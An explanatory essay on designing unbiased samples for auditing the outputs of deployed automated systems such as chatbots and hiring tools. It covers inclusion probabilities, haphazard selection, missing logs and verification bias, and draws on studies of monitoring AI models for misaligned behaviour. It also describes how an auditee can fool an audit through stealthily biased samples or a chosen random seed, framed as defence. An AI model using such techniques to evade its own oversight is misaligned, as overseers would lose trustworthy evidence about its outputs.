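# Unbiased sampling for auditing the outputs of deployed automated systems

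## What an output audit is and what its sample is for

In an output audit, people read what an automated system has produced and judge whether it was acceptable. The system might be a chatbot that answers customers or a model that screens job applications. Its log is usually far too long to read in full. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper on how the AI company Anthropic studies the use of its assistant, describes millions of messages a day and calls manual review impractical. Auditors therefore read a sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

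Financial auditors work the same way. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the board that regulates auditors of US public companies, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a class in order to evaluate some characteristic of the class. The standard says sampling is most useful for items the auditor has no special knowledge about. Likewise, if the overseers of an automated system already know which outputs tend to go wrong, they can check those directly and need a sample only for the rest of the log.

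*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, and "post-deployment" as the period after a system has gone into at least partial working operation. An output audit counts as monitoring under this definition. The paper lists the difference between monitoring and an audit among the field's open questions, along with how often to monitor.

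A system tested before release still needs an output audit. Rao and colleagues note that pre-release tests mostly run in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may behave differently when given the same input again. Tamkin and colleagues add that tests written in advance "can only test for issues we think to look for".

Ordinary software monitoring can also miss bad outputs. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, describe "silent failures", in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their quality gets worse. These failures produce no error message, so a person or a program has to judge the outputs themselves. Little is known about how well current monitoring does this. Of the 78 sources in their review that present an approach or a tool, 45 contain no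 formal evaluation of it and only nine evaluate it in live production.

### An invented example

Suppose a system sends 100,000 replies a month to a company's customers, and the company's reviewers have time to read 500 of them. 1,000 of the replies are bad. In 600 of these, the system promises a refund that the company does not offer. The company knows about this problem and has built an automatic flag for it, which marks 2,000 replies a month based on their wording. In the other 400 bad replies, the system gives the customer a wrong deadline, an error that nobody at the company has anticipated.

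| | Known type of failure | Unanticipated type | Acceptable | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 540 | 1 | 1,459 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged remainder | 60 | 399 | 97,541 | 98,000 |
| All outputs | 600 | 400 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

This is a good flag by the usual standards. It catches 90% of the failures it was meant for, and about 27% of the outputs it marks are bad, compared with less than 0.5% of those it doesn't mark. But there are so many unflagged outputs that they still include 459 of the 1,000 failures, and all but one of the wrong deadlines. The company knows only the right-hand column of the table and has to learn anything about the other columns from 500 readings.

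### Outputs, failures and the log

An *output* is one thing the system produced that a reviewer can judge on its own. Here that is a single reply. For a software agent that carries out a task in many steps, the whole run is a better unit because a correct final answer can hide an unsafe action earlier in the run, as Naveed and colleagues point out. The choice of unit also limits what an audit can find. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using its free service to generate search-engine spam. They describe such coordinated misuse as invisible in individual conversations, so a reviewer who judged those conversations one at a time might have passed them all.

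A *failure* is an output that a competent reviewer with enough time would judge unacceptable, whether or not the actual reviewers notice it. The 1,000 failures in the table therefore include any that reviewers miss. PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still not recognise the errors. An *unanticipated failure* is one of a kind that nobody built a flag, test or checklist to find.

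The *population* is the full set of outputs that the overseers want to draw a conclusion about. The *sampling frame* is the list or log they can draw from. In the example, both consist of the same 100,000 replies. In practice, the frame can omit part of the population. If replies sent through the company's phone app went to a separate server, and the reviewers drew only from the main log, they would learn nothing about the app's replies, however many others they read. PCAOB makes the same point about accounting, where sampling the recorded items cannot detect the omitted ones, so an auditor who suspects unrecorded sales should start from the shipping documents instead.

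Some harms do not appear in any log. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI, found grief among people whose AI companion had been discontinued, a harm with no direct equivalent in any of the expert lists the researchers reviewed. Withdrawing a product is not one of its outputs, so even a carefully drawn sample of outputs would not contain this harm.

The *sample* is the set of outputs that the reviewers read, 500 in the example. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of outputs in the same population over the same period. The rate for the whole table is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Refund promises make up 0.6 percentage points of that, and wrong deadlines 0.4.

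When counting failures, it is easy to forget to divide by the number of outputs. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report them, how much people use the system, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If the invented company's traffic doubled next month and the failure rate stayed at 1%, there would be 2,000 failures, and probably twice as many complaints, even though the system had not got any worse.

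Their case study, on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, shows how hard raw counts can be to interpret. One public database had two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They assessed the twelve as between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nine of the twelve were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of that total must come from the three composite accounts. They propose defining the question before counting anything, using the template "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. For the invented company, the question might be "Among replies that the system sent to customers, how many were failures per month?"

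### Estimating a rate and discovering a kind

The company could use its 500 readings to learn how often the system makes its known mistake, or to learn whether it makes some mistake that is not on anybody's list. A decent sample for one of these purposes is not necessarily a decent sample for the other.

One purpose of the sample is to estimate how many failures the whole log contains. If the reviewers draw 500 replies at random from the log, they should expect to find three unauthorised refund promises. Each sampled reply stands for 200 in the log, so three finds project to 600, the true number. PCAOB gives a similar example in dollars, in which an auditor who reads 50 items out of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 projects $60,000 for the whole. The projection depends on the reviewers applying the same definition of failure to every reply and knowing beforehand each reply's chance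 of entering the sample. It is also rough when failures are rare. In about nine months out of ten, the reviewers would find between one and six refund promises, which projects to anything from 200 to 1,200.

Discovering a problem takes fewer cases than estimating its rate, but reviewers must be free to record problems they weren't told to look for. The same 500 replies should contain about two wrong deadlines. Two cases are a poor basis for a rate, but one may be enough to reveal that the problem exists, and the company can then define it, build a flag for it and start counting. If the review form has only one box, "promises a refund we do not offer", the sample is still random and the refund estimate is just as good, but the reviewers have nowhere to record the two wrong deadlines.

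The way replies are chosen can also keep reviewers from discovering a problem. If the reviewers spend all 500 readings on replies picked at random from the flagged 2,000, they should find about 135 refund promises and get an excellent estimate of how often the flag is right. But only one flagged reply contains a wrong deadline, and they have a one-in-four chance of reading it.

Other designs find new kinds of failure but give almost no information about how common they are. A company that reads its angriest complaints may well find the deadline problem, but it won't know whether the log contains 4 such replies or 400. The social media comments behind *Move Fast and Mend Things* have the same strength and weakness. Anthropic's tool Clio is also mainly for discovery. It has a model summarise conversations, groups similar ones and describes each group, so that an analyst can browse for "unknown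 unknowns" without deciding in advance what to search for. In 2024 a run over 100,000 conversations, the invented company's monthly volume, cost $48.81. To protect privacy, however, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. And if it grouped the company's replies by topic, 400 wrong deadlines scattered over many topics might not appear as a group.

Statisticians already use the term "discovery sampling" in a slightly different sense. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a help page for sampling software from PNNL, a US national laboratory, defines the aim as finding, with high probability, at least one unacceptable item if at least a given share of the items are unacceptable. The standard case is contamination in a building, though the method works for any finite population. It assumes that the inspector classifies every item correctly.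 With a swab and a known contaminant, that depends on how good the test is, but when nobody has yet described the kind of failure, recognizing it is most of the difficulty. The method gives the chance that a bad output reaches the reviewer, but not the chance that the reviewer will recognize it as bad.

A recent OpenAI project pursued both aims separately. Its method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations with an unreleased model to see how it would have answered. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 listed categories, using another model to do the labelling. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use. The researchers also registered in advance a separate hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above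 about 0.003%. In the invented log, that rate would be three replies a month, so the wrong deadlines are more than a hundred times as common. Anyone can check a forecast for a listed category against a later count, but a finding of "nothing new" depends on the method's ability to recognise new kinds of misbehaviour, which labels for 20 known categories do not provide by themselves. OpenAI does report that the simulations helped to find new forms of misalignment before release.

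### Three meanings of "bias"

"Bias" has a technical meaning in sampling that differs from its meaning in most public discussion of AI. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), another NIST publication, distinguishes statistical, human and systemic bias, and all three can occur in the same audit.

Statistical bias is a systematic distortion in a result, unlike random error, which averages out over many samples. If the invented company used the failure rate among flagged replies as its estimate for the whole system, it would get about 27% instead of 1%. Reading more flagged replies would only make it more confident in the wrong number. A random sample of the whole log might give 0.6% one month and 1.4% the next, but it would still be unbiased because these errors are random.

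Confirmation bias is the tendency to prefer information that fits what one already believes, both in searching for it and in interpreting it. A reviewer convinced that the system mainly gets refunds wrong may pass a reply that gives a wrong deadline because it promises no refund. This can happen even with a perfectly random sample. Schwartz and colleagues also list the streetlight effect, the tendency to search only where it is easiest to look, and caution that being aware of such biases does not control them.

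In the phrase "bias audit", "bias" usually means unfair treatment of groups. New York City's law on automated hiring tools (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, which must include testing the tool for disparate impact. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a legally protected group from a practice that looks neutral. The city's guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires the auditor to calculate selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the ratios between them, normally from records of the tool's use. If a tool passed 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women (invented figures), the ratio would be 0.6. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

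An auditor can run that calculation on every decision in the records, which rules out sampling bias, and still find that the tool is badly biased against women. A hiring tool could also pass with a ratio of exactly 1 while misreading the dates on 400 applications a month, as long as the errors affected all the groups equally.

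## When a sample is unbiased

Whether a sample is unbiased depends on the chance each output had of being selected before the draw, so nobody can tell by reading the outputs in it. Two reviewers could end up with the same 500 outputs, one by using a random number generator and the other by clicking on whatever looked interesting, and only the random draw would support an estimate for the whole log.

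### Inclusion probability

Statisticians call this chance the reply's *inclusion probability*. A *probability sample* comes from a chance mechanism that gives every output in the sampling frame a known inclusion probability above zero. The simplest kind is a *simple random sample*, in which every possible set of 500 replies is equally likely to be chosen. Each of the invented company's 100,000 replies then has an inclusion probability of 500/100,000, or 1 in 200.

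The encyclopedia entry *Sample Surveys* uses a container of apples to explain why sampling needs a chance mechanism. A shopper who judges the container by its top layer will do well if the apples are mixed, and badly if the grocer has put the best ones on top. Choosing apples by random numbers spreads the sample through the whole container, so the grocer's arrangement no longer matters. In the company's log, the top layer might be the most recent replies or the first page of search results.

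### From a sample to an estimate

If the reviewers know the inclusion probabilities, they can turn their findings into an estimate for the whole log. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) described a general method in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. The reviewers divide each failure they find by its inclusion probability and add up the results:

Estimated number of failures = Σ yₖ / πₖ, summed over the sampled outputs

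Here yₖ is 1 if output k is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable, and πₖ is the output's inclusion probability. If every output has a 1 in 200 chance of being sampled, five failures in the sample give an estimate of 5 × 200 = 1,000 failures among all outputs.

*Unequal probability sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook, proves that this estimate is unbiased, or right on average. If the reviewers could repeat the draw many times, output k would turn up in a fraction πₖ of the samples and add yₖ/πₖ to the estimate each time. Its average contribution is πₖ × yₖ/πₖ = yₖ, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Adding these averages over the whole log gives the true number of failures.

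The proof requires every πₖ to be above zero, because an output that can never enter the sample adds nothing to the estimate, however often the reviewers repeat the draw. The outputs don't have to enter the sample independently, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent.

Even an unbiased estimate can be far off in a single month. The usual measure of this error is the *standard error*, the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated draws. For a failure rate p and a simple random sample of n outputs from a much larger log, it is about √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.01 and n = 500, the standard error is just under 0.45 percentage points, or about 445 failures in a log of 100,000 replies that contains 1,000 failures. Reviewers would have to read 2,000 replies to halve it.

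### Unbiased, representative and precise

Equal chances of selection are convenient but not necessary. EGAP, a research network on governance and politics, notes in a methods guide that some units may have a greater chance than others, provided the researcher knows each unit's chance. Suppose the company's reviewers have more time at weekends, so they read one in 100 weekend replies and one in 300 weekday replies. All the figures here are invented.

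| | Weekend | Weekday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the log | 25,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures in the log | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | |
| Replies read | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Failures found, on average | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Failures found, divided by inclusion probability | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

If the reviewers ignored the unequal chances, they would report six failures in 500, or 1.2%. Dividing by the inclusion probabilities brings the average estimate back to 1,000 failures, or 1%. The uneven schedule slightly reduces precision, raising the standard error from about 445 failures to about 467.

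Unequal chances of selection can also make an estimate more precise. According to *Unequal probability sampling*, the error would be zero if the chances were proportional to the quantity that the survey measures. Nobody can set the chances exactly this way without already knowing the answers, so survey designers base them on something related that they do know. The best chances for one quantity may be far from the best for another, according to the same chapter. If the company gave replies that mention refunds a higher chance of selection, it would get a more precise estimate of the refund problem, but probably a worse one of the wrong deadlines.

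An unbiased design will sometimes produce a strange sample. With 1,000 failures in the log, a simple random sample of 500 will contain no failures in about 0.7% of months and ten or more in about 3%. If reviewers throw out a sample because it looks wrong and draw another, outputs that tend to make a sample look wrong become less likely to be selected, by an unknown amount.

"Representative" is a vaguer word than "unbiased". *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) quotes US auditing guidance under which a sample is representative if it leads to conclusions similar to those from checking everything, within the limits of sampling risk. That is a reasonable aim, but the international standard on audit sampling, as it appears in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, advises auditors to choose items with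 "characteristics typical of the population". This would be poor advice for someone looking for rare failures, because a reviewer who tried to pick typical replies might well avoid the odd-looking ones.

Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021) give a more exact condition in *A note on efficient audit sample selection*. Their auditor has an error-prone measure of every item and wants to check some items properly. Selection may depend on background characteristics whose population distribution the auditor knows, but among items that share those characteristics, it should not depend on the error-prone measure. In the invented company, the day of the week is a background characteristic and the automatic flag is an error-prone measure of failure. A sample with too many weekend replies is easy to correct. But if flagged weekend replies are also more likely to be selected than unflagged ones,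 correcting for the day alone will leave a bias.

The method is for auditors who have already checked some items and want to reuse them. It adds new items, and drops old ones where necessary, until the sample comes as close as possible to meeting the condition. However, it assumes that selection has no further connection with the truth once the auditor has accounted for the known characteristics and the error-prone measure. Replies that the company read because customers complained would often break this assumption, since many customers complain because the reply was wrong.

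### Picking without a pattern

Reviewers without a random number generator often scroll through a log and pick entries arbitrarily. Financial auditors call this *haphazard selection*. Chartered Accountants Ireland describes it as following no structured technique but trying to avoid any conscious bias, such as skipping items that are difficult to locate or always taking the first entry on a page. But unconscious preferences also change the inclusion probabilities.

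Statisticians raised this worry in the 1950s, and some experts on audit sampling recommended making haphazard samples up to twice as large to compensate. Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) tested this remedy in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size* by asking 142 participants to pick haphazard samples from two populations. Some items turned up too often, and larger samples made no statistically significant difference to this in one population and brought only a minor improvement in the other.

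*Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001), a summary by the same researchers, adds that the participants were undergraduate accounting students, who chose from simulated inventory bins and vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced their choices. Experienced auditors might do better than students, though the job doesn't obviously train people to choose at random.

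Reading more replies doesn't correct a bias in how they are chosen. Suppose half of a company's 100,000 replies are long, and all 400 wrong deadlines are in long replies. A reviewer who prefers short replies picks three of them for every long one. If she reads 500 replies, 125 are long, and she can expect to find one wrong deadline. Her estimate of the error rate is then 0.2%, half the true rate of 0.4%. If she reads 1,000 replies, she can expect to find two, and the estimate is still 0.2%.

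Reviewers of outputs usually choose from a list on a screen, which differs from choosing among physical bins. The researchers suspected in 2001 that lists would cause bias too, and Hall, Higson and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Haphazard sampling* by comparing haphazard samples from lists of records with random ones. They expected a difference because people try to save effort and vary their selections, and because some entries look different from others. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013), their summary of the work, reports that three experiments confirmed multiple differences between the two kinds of sample.

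Random samples are less varied than most people expect. A simple random sample of 500 replies from the company's log contains, on average, about two and a half pairs of adjacent replies. Someone choosing replies for variety would avoid such pairs. If a fault in the system caused a short burst of consecutive failures, that person would be less likely to see two of them together and notice the burst.

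Auditing standards allow haphazard selection. The PCAOB requires that all items have "an opportunity to be selected" and names haphazard and random-based selection as two ways to get a representative sample. This requirement is weaker than the known probability that the Horvitz–Thompson method needs. The international standard also lists haphazard selection among the principal methods, but rules it out for statistical sampling, in which every item must have a known chance of being selected.

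Christensen and colleagues surveyed six large international audit firms, including the Big Four. In tests of a client's internal controls, five of the six permitted haphazard selection, and only one of those five mentioned requiring a larger sample in return. For tests of individual transactions and balances, all six used it in some form and three imposed some penalty. US guidance suggests that firms imposing a penalty make the sample 10 to 50% larger. Hall and colleagues saw little or no benefit from larger samples, so such a penalty is unlikely to remove the bias.

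Random selection is easier from an output log than in a warehouse, where an auditor may have to walk a lot to reach the selected items. The outputs are already in a file and a spreadsheet can draw 500 row numbers in a moment, so reviewers can't cite the effort as a reason to avoid random selection.

### Outputs missing from the log

Outputs may be missing from the sampling frame because the system never logged them, somebody deleted them, or a privacy rule blocks access to them. These outputs have an inclusion probability of zero, so the proof above does not apply to them.

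Even a company that owns the logs can leave large gaps in its sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's failures from past conversations. The researchers drew users' messages uniformly at random, but only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API through which other companies' software uses the models, and the coding tool Codex, although a separate experiment did use employees' Codex traffic. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with file attachments. They acknowledge that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic, so the same failure rates may not apply to a business that mostly uses the API to process documents.

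Suppose 10,000 of the invented company's replies went to customers who had opted out of logging, and the reviewers estimate a failure rate of 1% among the other 90,000. If the missing replies fail at 3%, the overall rate is 1.2%. If nothing is known about them, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%, and reading more of the logged replies won't narrow that range much. The company could instead adjust for differences in topic or customer type, but it would have to assume that replies to opted-out customers fail as often as comparable replies to logged customers, and the log contains no evidence about that.

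Missing chats bias the estimate more when failures cause them to go missing. If customers deleted half of the chats with a wrong deadline before the reviewers drew their sample, even a perfectly random sample of the remaining chats would give a rate of about 0.2% for this failure instead of 0.4%.

Sometimes an output is on the list but reviewers can't open it. The PCAOB has a sensible rule for the similar case of a missing document. The auditor has to look for other evidence only if the conclusion would change were every unexamined item wrong. Suppose the company's reviewers draw 500 replies, cannot open ten of them, and find five failures among the rest. The failure rate in the sample is then between 1% and 3%. Replacing the ten with replies that do open, without reporting it, would hide the fact that ten could not be reviewed.

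The gap is much larger for outside researchers, who usually can't sample a company's private logs. They may use a public collection of conversations instead. One such collection, WildChat, contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, from people who received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats released. OpenAI's researchers tested it by taking 100,000 random WildChat conversations, having three newer models rewrite the last reply, and comparing the rates of bad behaviour with those in ChatGPT traffic after each model's release. On average, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic.

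An old and self-selected frame adds surprisingly little error on average, but the error varies widely. In a companion analysis of five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. For six kinds of failure connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the frame contained little agentic work to sample.

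Both error factors also measure error against the rate in OpenAI's filtered traffic, so they can't show how well either source would predict failures among Enterprise or API users. Only OpenAI could have made this comparison. An outsider who used WildChat to study another company's model would have no private rate to check the estimate against.

### Replies, conversations and users

Even with a complete log, the result depends on whether reviewers sample replies or whole conversations. OpenAI's study sampled single messages and reported failures per 100,000 replies. A conversation with 20 replies is then roughly 20 times as likely to appear in the sample as a conversation with one. This is appropriate for estimating a rate per reply, but to estimate a rate per conversation, the reviewers would have to correct for length by giving each sampled reply from the longer conversation one-twentieth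 the weight of a reply from the one-reply conversation.

The failure rate per reply can differ a great deal from the share of conversations that contain a failure. Suppose the company's 100,000 replies belong to 20,000 conversations of five replies each, and 1,000 of the replies are failures, a rate of 1% per reply. If the failures are all in different conversations, 5% of conversations contain one. If the system tends to repeat its mistake, so that failures fill whole conversations, only 1% do.

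Reviewers often prefer to read whole conversations because they need the context. The company could draw 100 conversations at random and judge all five replies in each, which also gives 500 readings. Every reply still has a 1 in 200 chance of being selected, so the estimate remains unbiased, but it may be much less precise. Once a reviewer has seen a wrong deadline in a conversation, finding the same error in the next four replies adds little information.

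Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. For groups of m outputs, it is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the outputs in a group are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different groups, and 1 if each group's outputs either all fail or are all acceptable. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 500 readings then give about as much precision as 167 independent ones, and the standard error at a 1% failure rate grows from 0.45 to 0.77 percentage points.

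Drawing whole conversations can reduce the chance of discovering a new kind of failure even more. A simple random sample of 500 replies has about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 400 wrong deadlines. If those 400 fill 80 whole conversations, a draw of 100 conversations has only a 33% chance of including any of them. The same happens when reviewers draw users and read everything each user received, and a few heavy users can make the loss larger. Reviewers who need context can avoid most of this loss by drawing single replies, reading the surrounding conversation for background and judging only the reply they drew.

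### Who draws the sample

So far we have assumed that the people choosing the outputs are honest, if sometimes careless. But a company that has to satisfy a regulator or a customer has a reason to choose outputs that look good, and such selection can be very hard to detect afterwards.

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how a company that makes unfair decisions could choose a subset of its records to publish as evidence of fairness. If the company simply picked records until the approval rates for two groups matched, an outsider might notice that the people in the sample had, say, an unnatural spread of ages or postcodes. The paper's algorithm also makes the rates match, but it looks for the sample that changes the overall distribution of the data least. It measures the change by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total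 movement needed to turn one distribution into another.

In one experiment, an invented lender favoured one group so that its approval rates differed by 20 percentage points. The algorithm chose 200 of 1,000 records so that the difference among them was below 10 points. A detector then compared the incomes in the published records with those of 200 independently drawn applicants. At the setting most favourable to the lender, the statistical tests flagged the chosen records about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest sample. Results were similar with real records of criminal defendants' risk scores, where the chosen subset was as close to independent data as a random one.

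Their detector had access to the independent applicants' characteristics but not to the decisions about them. This restriction is realistic for an outsider, and the cheat depends on it, because an auditor who could draw records at random and see the decisions would calculate the approval rates directly.

The invented company could easily use the same trick, replacing every flagged reply in the sample with an unflagged one of the same length, topic and date. A regulator who checked the mix of topics would find nothing wrong.

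The simplest protection is to let someone other than the company draw the sample. If the company has to draw it, it can use a published *random seed*, a starting number from which a given program always produces the same "random" selection. Anyone with the seed, the program and the numbered list of outputs can repeat the draw and check that the company handed over the selected outputs.

But the company must not choose the seed. A simple random sample of 500 misses all 2,000 flagged replies about once in 25,000 draws, and a computer can try 25,000 seeds very quickly. The company could publish a seed that missed them all. Everybody would be able to reproduce the draw, but the sample would contain 2.3 failures on average instead of five.

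Before the seed is chosen, the company should fix its numbered list and publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters it. If the company knew the seed beforehand, it could renumber the list so that the draw landed on good replies. For the same reason, the seed should come from a source that the company can't control or predict, such as a public lottery or dice that the auditor rolls. Even a fair draw can't include replies that the company removed before it fixed the list, so the auditor should compare the list's length with an independent count, such as the number of messages that the company's delivery service billed for that month.

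## Samples chosen because something looked wrong

Reviewers often open an output because a customer complained about it, a filter matched a phrase in it, or they had a hunch. Outputs chosen for such reasons form a *suspicion-based sample*. A *curated set* is a collection of outputs or prompts that somebody picked by hand, or kept because they caused failures before, and that overseers reuse for testing or review.

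A careful and honest team can assemble either of these and still learn very little from it about the whole log.

### Flagged replies against random ones

The invented company's reviewers, who read 500 replies a month, could draw them at random from the 2,000 flagged replies or from all 100,000.

| | 500 flagged replies | 500 replies from the whole log |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found, on average | 135 | 5 |
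| Failure rate in the sample, on average | 27% | 1% |
| Readings per failure found | 3.7 | 100 |
| Wrong deadlines found, on average | 0.25 | 2 |
| Chance of finding at least one wrong deadline | 25% | 87% |

In the whole log, 0.4% of replies contain a wrong deadline, so a reviewer who reads 500 random replies has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Reading 72 random replies would give the reviewer a 25% chance, the same as reading 500 flagged ones.

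The case against drawing conclusions about the log from the flagged replies has four steps:

1. A signal, such as a flag or a complaint, decides which outputs the reviewers read.
2. The signal picks up some kinds of failure more readily than others.
3. The failures in the sample therefore differ from those in the log, in number and in kind, by an amount that depends on what the signal misses.
4. Reading the selected outputs does not reveal what the signal misses.

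If this is right, an auditor who reads only flagged replies, however many, cannot determine the failure rate of the whole log or rule out other kinds of failure in it.

People build flags to find particular failures, so a flag will usually favour those failures over others. Whether a particular signal favours some kinds of failure is still an empirical question. A flag that marked every reply whose reference number ended in 7 would probably favour none, and reading its 10,000 replies would be about as good as reading 10,000 chosen at random. Complaints are selective too, because customers will notice when a promised refund never arrives but may never find out that they were told a deadline a week too early.

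The distortion can sometimes be corrected. If the company knew from other evidence that its flag catches 90% of refund promises, it could divide the 540 flagged promises by 0.9 to get the true total of 600. It can't do this for wrong deadlines, because it can't measure the flag's catch rate for a failure that nobody has described.

The argument depends on the claim that reviewers can learn nothing about the missed errors from the flagged replies. A second company could have the same 2,000 flagged replies but 39,900 wrong deadlines among its unflagged replies instead of 399. Its reviewers would read the same text and write the same report. Failures may well tend to occur together, so that a system that often gets refunds wrong probably gets deadlines wrong too, but somebody would have to read some of the unflagged replies to test that guess.

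A suspicion-based sample can even be better than a random one at finding an unanticipated failure. If the flag marked seven or more of the 400 wrong deadlines, reading 500 flagged cases would be at least as likely to find one as reading 500 random cases. A broad flag, such as one for customers who ask the same question twice, might mark that many, but the company can't know beforehand whether its flag will.

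### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have known about a version of this problem for decades. They judge a cheap test by comparing it with a *gold standard*, a more reliable and usually more invasive examination. But doctors tend to order the gold standard only for patients who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer.

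The resulting error is called *verification bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that when only positive cases get the gold standard, researchers overestimate the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it marks) and underestimate its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). The invented company would see an extreme case of this if its reviewers read only flagged replies. They would know only of failures the flag had marked, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100%, when it actually marks 541 of the 1,000 failures, or 54%. Every reply they had confirmed as acceptable would be a false alarm, so its specificity would appear to be zero, when it is actually 98.5%.

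Researchers often overlook verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had verification bias the researchers had not recognised. A later review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction. It needs some verified cases among the negatives, and it assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who got the gold standard are no sicker or healthier than the rest. For the company, the calculation would be:

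Share of failures that the flag catches = F·r_F / (F·r_F + U·r_U)

F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, and r_F and r_U are the failure rates among the replies reviewers read in each group. With the true rates, this gives 541/(541 + 459), or 54%.

The weak point is r_U. Suppose the reviewers know the flagged rate exactly and read 250 unflagged replies at random. They have a 31% chance of finding no failures, in which case they would conclude that the flag catches every failure. If they find one, they would project 392 missed failures and estimate that the flag catches 58% of failures. If they find two, the estimate drops to 41%. The estimate therefore depends on one or two replies. The simulation study that uses the PSA example also found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives.

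Researchers sometimes apply a weaker standard to the negatives instead. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the gold-standard examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on a lack of later evidence of an embolism. A company does something similar when it counts an unflagged reply as acceptable because the customer never complained.

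In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) evaluated a maternal-health chatbot in India that answers risky questions with templates written by experts. Of 781 real questions, 17 triggered a template. Three experts checked all 17 and judged 15 of the decisions correct. This is a fair measure of how often the trigger is right when it fires, but it doesn't measure how many emergencies the trigger missed. An AI judge scored the handling of emergencies across all 781 questions, but the researchers report no expert check of the other 764 for missed emergencies.

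They instead measured misses on test questions in three languages, based on 150 invented patients. The system caught 239 of the 270 cases that needed care and raised a false alarm on 24 of the 180 that didn't, or 13%. At that rate, if most of the 781 real questions were routine, roughly 100 would have triggered a false alarm, but only 17 triggered any template. The false-alarm rate evidently did not carry over to the real questions, so there is reason to doubt that the miss rate did.

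### Outcomes that never happen

A doctor could in principle order a biopsy for a man with a low PSA, but in other settings the missing answer doesn't exist. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied settings such as bail, where a judge releases some defendants and jails others until trial. Only released defendants can miss their court date, so if a model would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can find out whether the model was right.

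The problem is common wherever a decision screens people in or out, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around this with a method called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are on record. The researchers remove the defendants the model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare how the remaining defendants behaved with how those released by the stricter judge behaved. The comparison requires the two judges to have received similar cases. It also gives no information about defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

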